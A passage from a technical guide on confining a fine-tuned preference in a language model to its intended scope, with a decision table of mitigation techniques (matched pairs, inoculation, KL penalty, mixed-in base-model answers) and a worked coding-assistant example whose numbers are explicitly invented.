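The developer first trains the preference without any mitigation. If the model passes the spill-over and clear-loss tests, including those with cues from the training data, no mitigation is needed. Otherwise, the developer can narrow the choice of techniques by answering four questions.

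| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers write cases where the favoured option loses? | Add matched pairs, with the most near the boundary of the scope | Use the starting model's answers to nearby out-of-scope requests |
| Can an instruction name the excess without also producing the wanted preference? | Inoculate if the data contain faults that nobody can fully remove | Clean the data, or consider an inoculation adapter |
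| Are the starting model's output probabilities available? | Apply a KL penalty to out-of-scope prompts | Mix in answers sampled from the starting model |
| Will training continue afterwards? | Keep the counterexamples and the penalty or mixed-in answers in every later stage that contains the preference | Run the full tests on the final model, and again if the product's prompts change |

Cases where the preference should lose come first because they teach the model which facts override it. If engineers can't agree on which option loses, they should reconsider the written scope, since no training technique can set a boundary they haven't agreed on.

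As with an inoculation adapter, an instruction that names the excess helps only if some of the training answers show it.

The answer to the third question often depends on who hosts the model. A developer with the weights can compute the penalty directly. A developer who uses a company's fine-tuning service may receive only text, but can sample the starting model's answers before training and mix them into the training data. The goblin results suggest that this works almost as well as the penalty.

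Training one preference into a model's default behaviour can make later preferences harder to confine to a prompt, even when they concern a different behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to agree with users under three system prompts, and agreement was on average 20.7 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others. When they had already trained the goblin habit into the model without a system prompt, the gap was only 7.4 points.

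### The coding assistant's choice

All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has 4,000 everyday requests answered with the standard library. Before training, the team sets three limits:

- Retention must be at least 85%.
- The share of JavaScript answers that avoid packages may rise by at most 5 points.
- The clear-loss rate may rise by at most 3 points, both on plain requests and on those that ask for a docstring.

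Checking for a 3-point rise from 1.8% takes about 550 prompts by the earlier formula, while a 1-point limit would have needed about 3,500.

The plain preference training fails, with a clear-loss rate of 11.9%. Because the answer to the first question is yes, engineers write 400 matched pairs covering security, correctness, speed and users who have already chosen a package.

For the second question, the developer reviews 200 random training answers and finds three home-made ciphers, which suggests about 60 in the whole set. Searching the code for hash functions finds most of them, and the engineers correct those. The developer also tries the instruction "Use the standard library even where a package is clearly better" on the starting model, which raises the in-scope rate from 50% to 80%. By the earlier formula, inoculating with this instruction would retain only about 21% of the preference,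 so the team decides against it.

The developer has the model's weights, so the answer to the third question is also yes. The team applies a KL penalty on 800 out-of-scope prompts. About half are JavaScript requests, and the rest are encryption and large-data requests in varied formats. Engineers have checked that the starting model handles these prompts well.

| Model | In-scope rate | Retention | JavaScript answers that avoid packages | Clear-loss rate | Clear-loss rate with a docstring request |
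|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | | 20% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Plain preference training | 88% | 100% | 31% | 11.9% | 17.0% |
| Matched pairs | 86% | 95% | 30% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Matched pairs and a light KL penalty | 84% | 89% | 22% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Matched pairs and a heavy KL penalty | 74% | 63% | 20% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The matched pairs fix most of the plain encryption requests but barely affect JavaScript, which none of the pairs cover, and the docstring cue still brings the preference back. Adding the light penalty meets every limit. The heavy penalty improves the last three columns slightly but loses another quarter of the wanted preference, so the developer chooses the light one.

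The answer to the fourth question is also yes, because the team plans to train the assistant each month on answers that customers accepted, most of which use the standard library. In a trial without the pairs and the penalty, one month of this training raises the clear-loss rate when a docstring is requested from 3.9% to 8.5%. With both, the rate reaches only 4.1%, so the developer keeps them in the monthly training and reruns the tests before each release.
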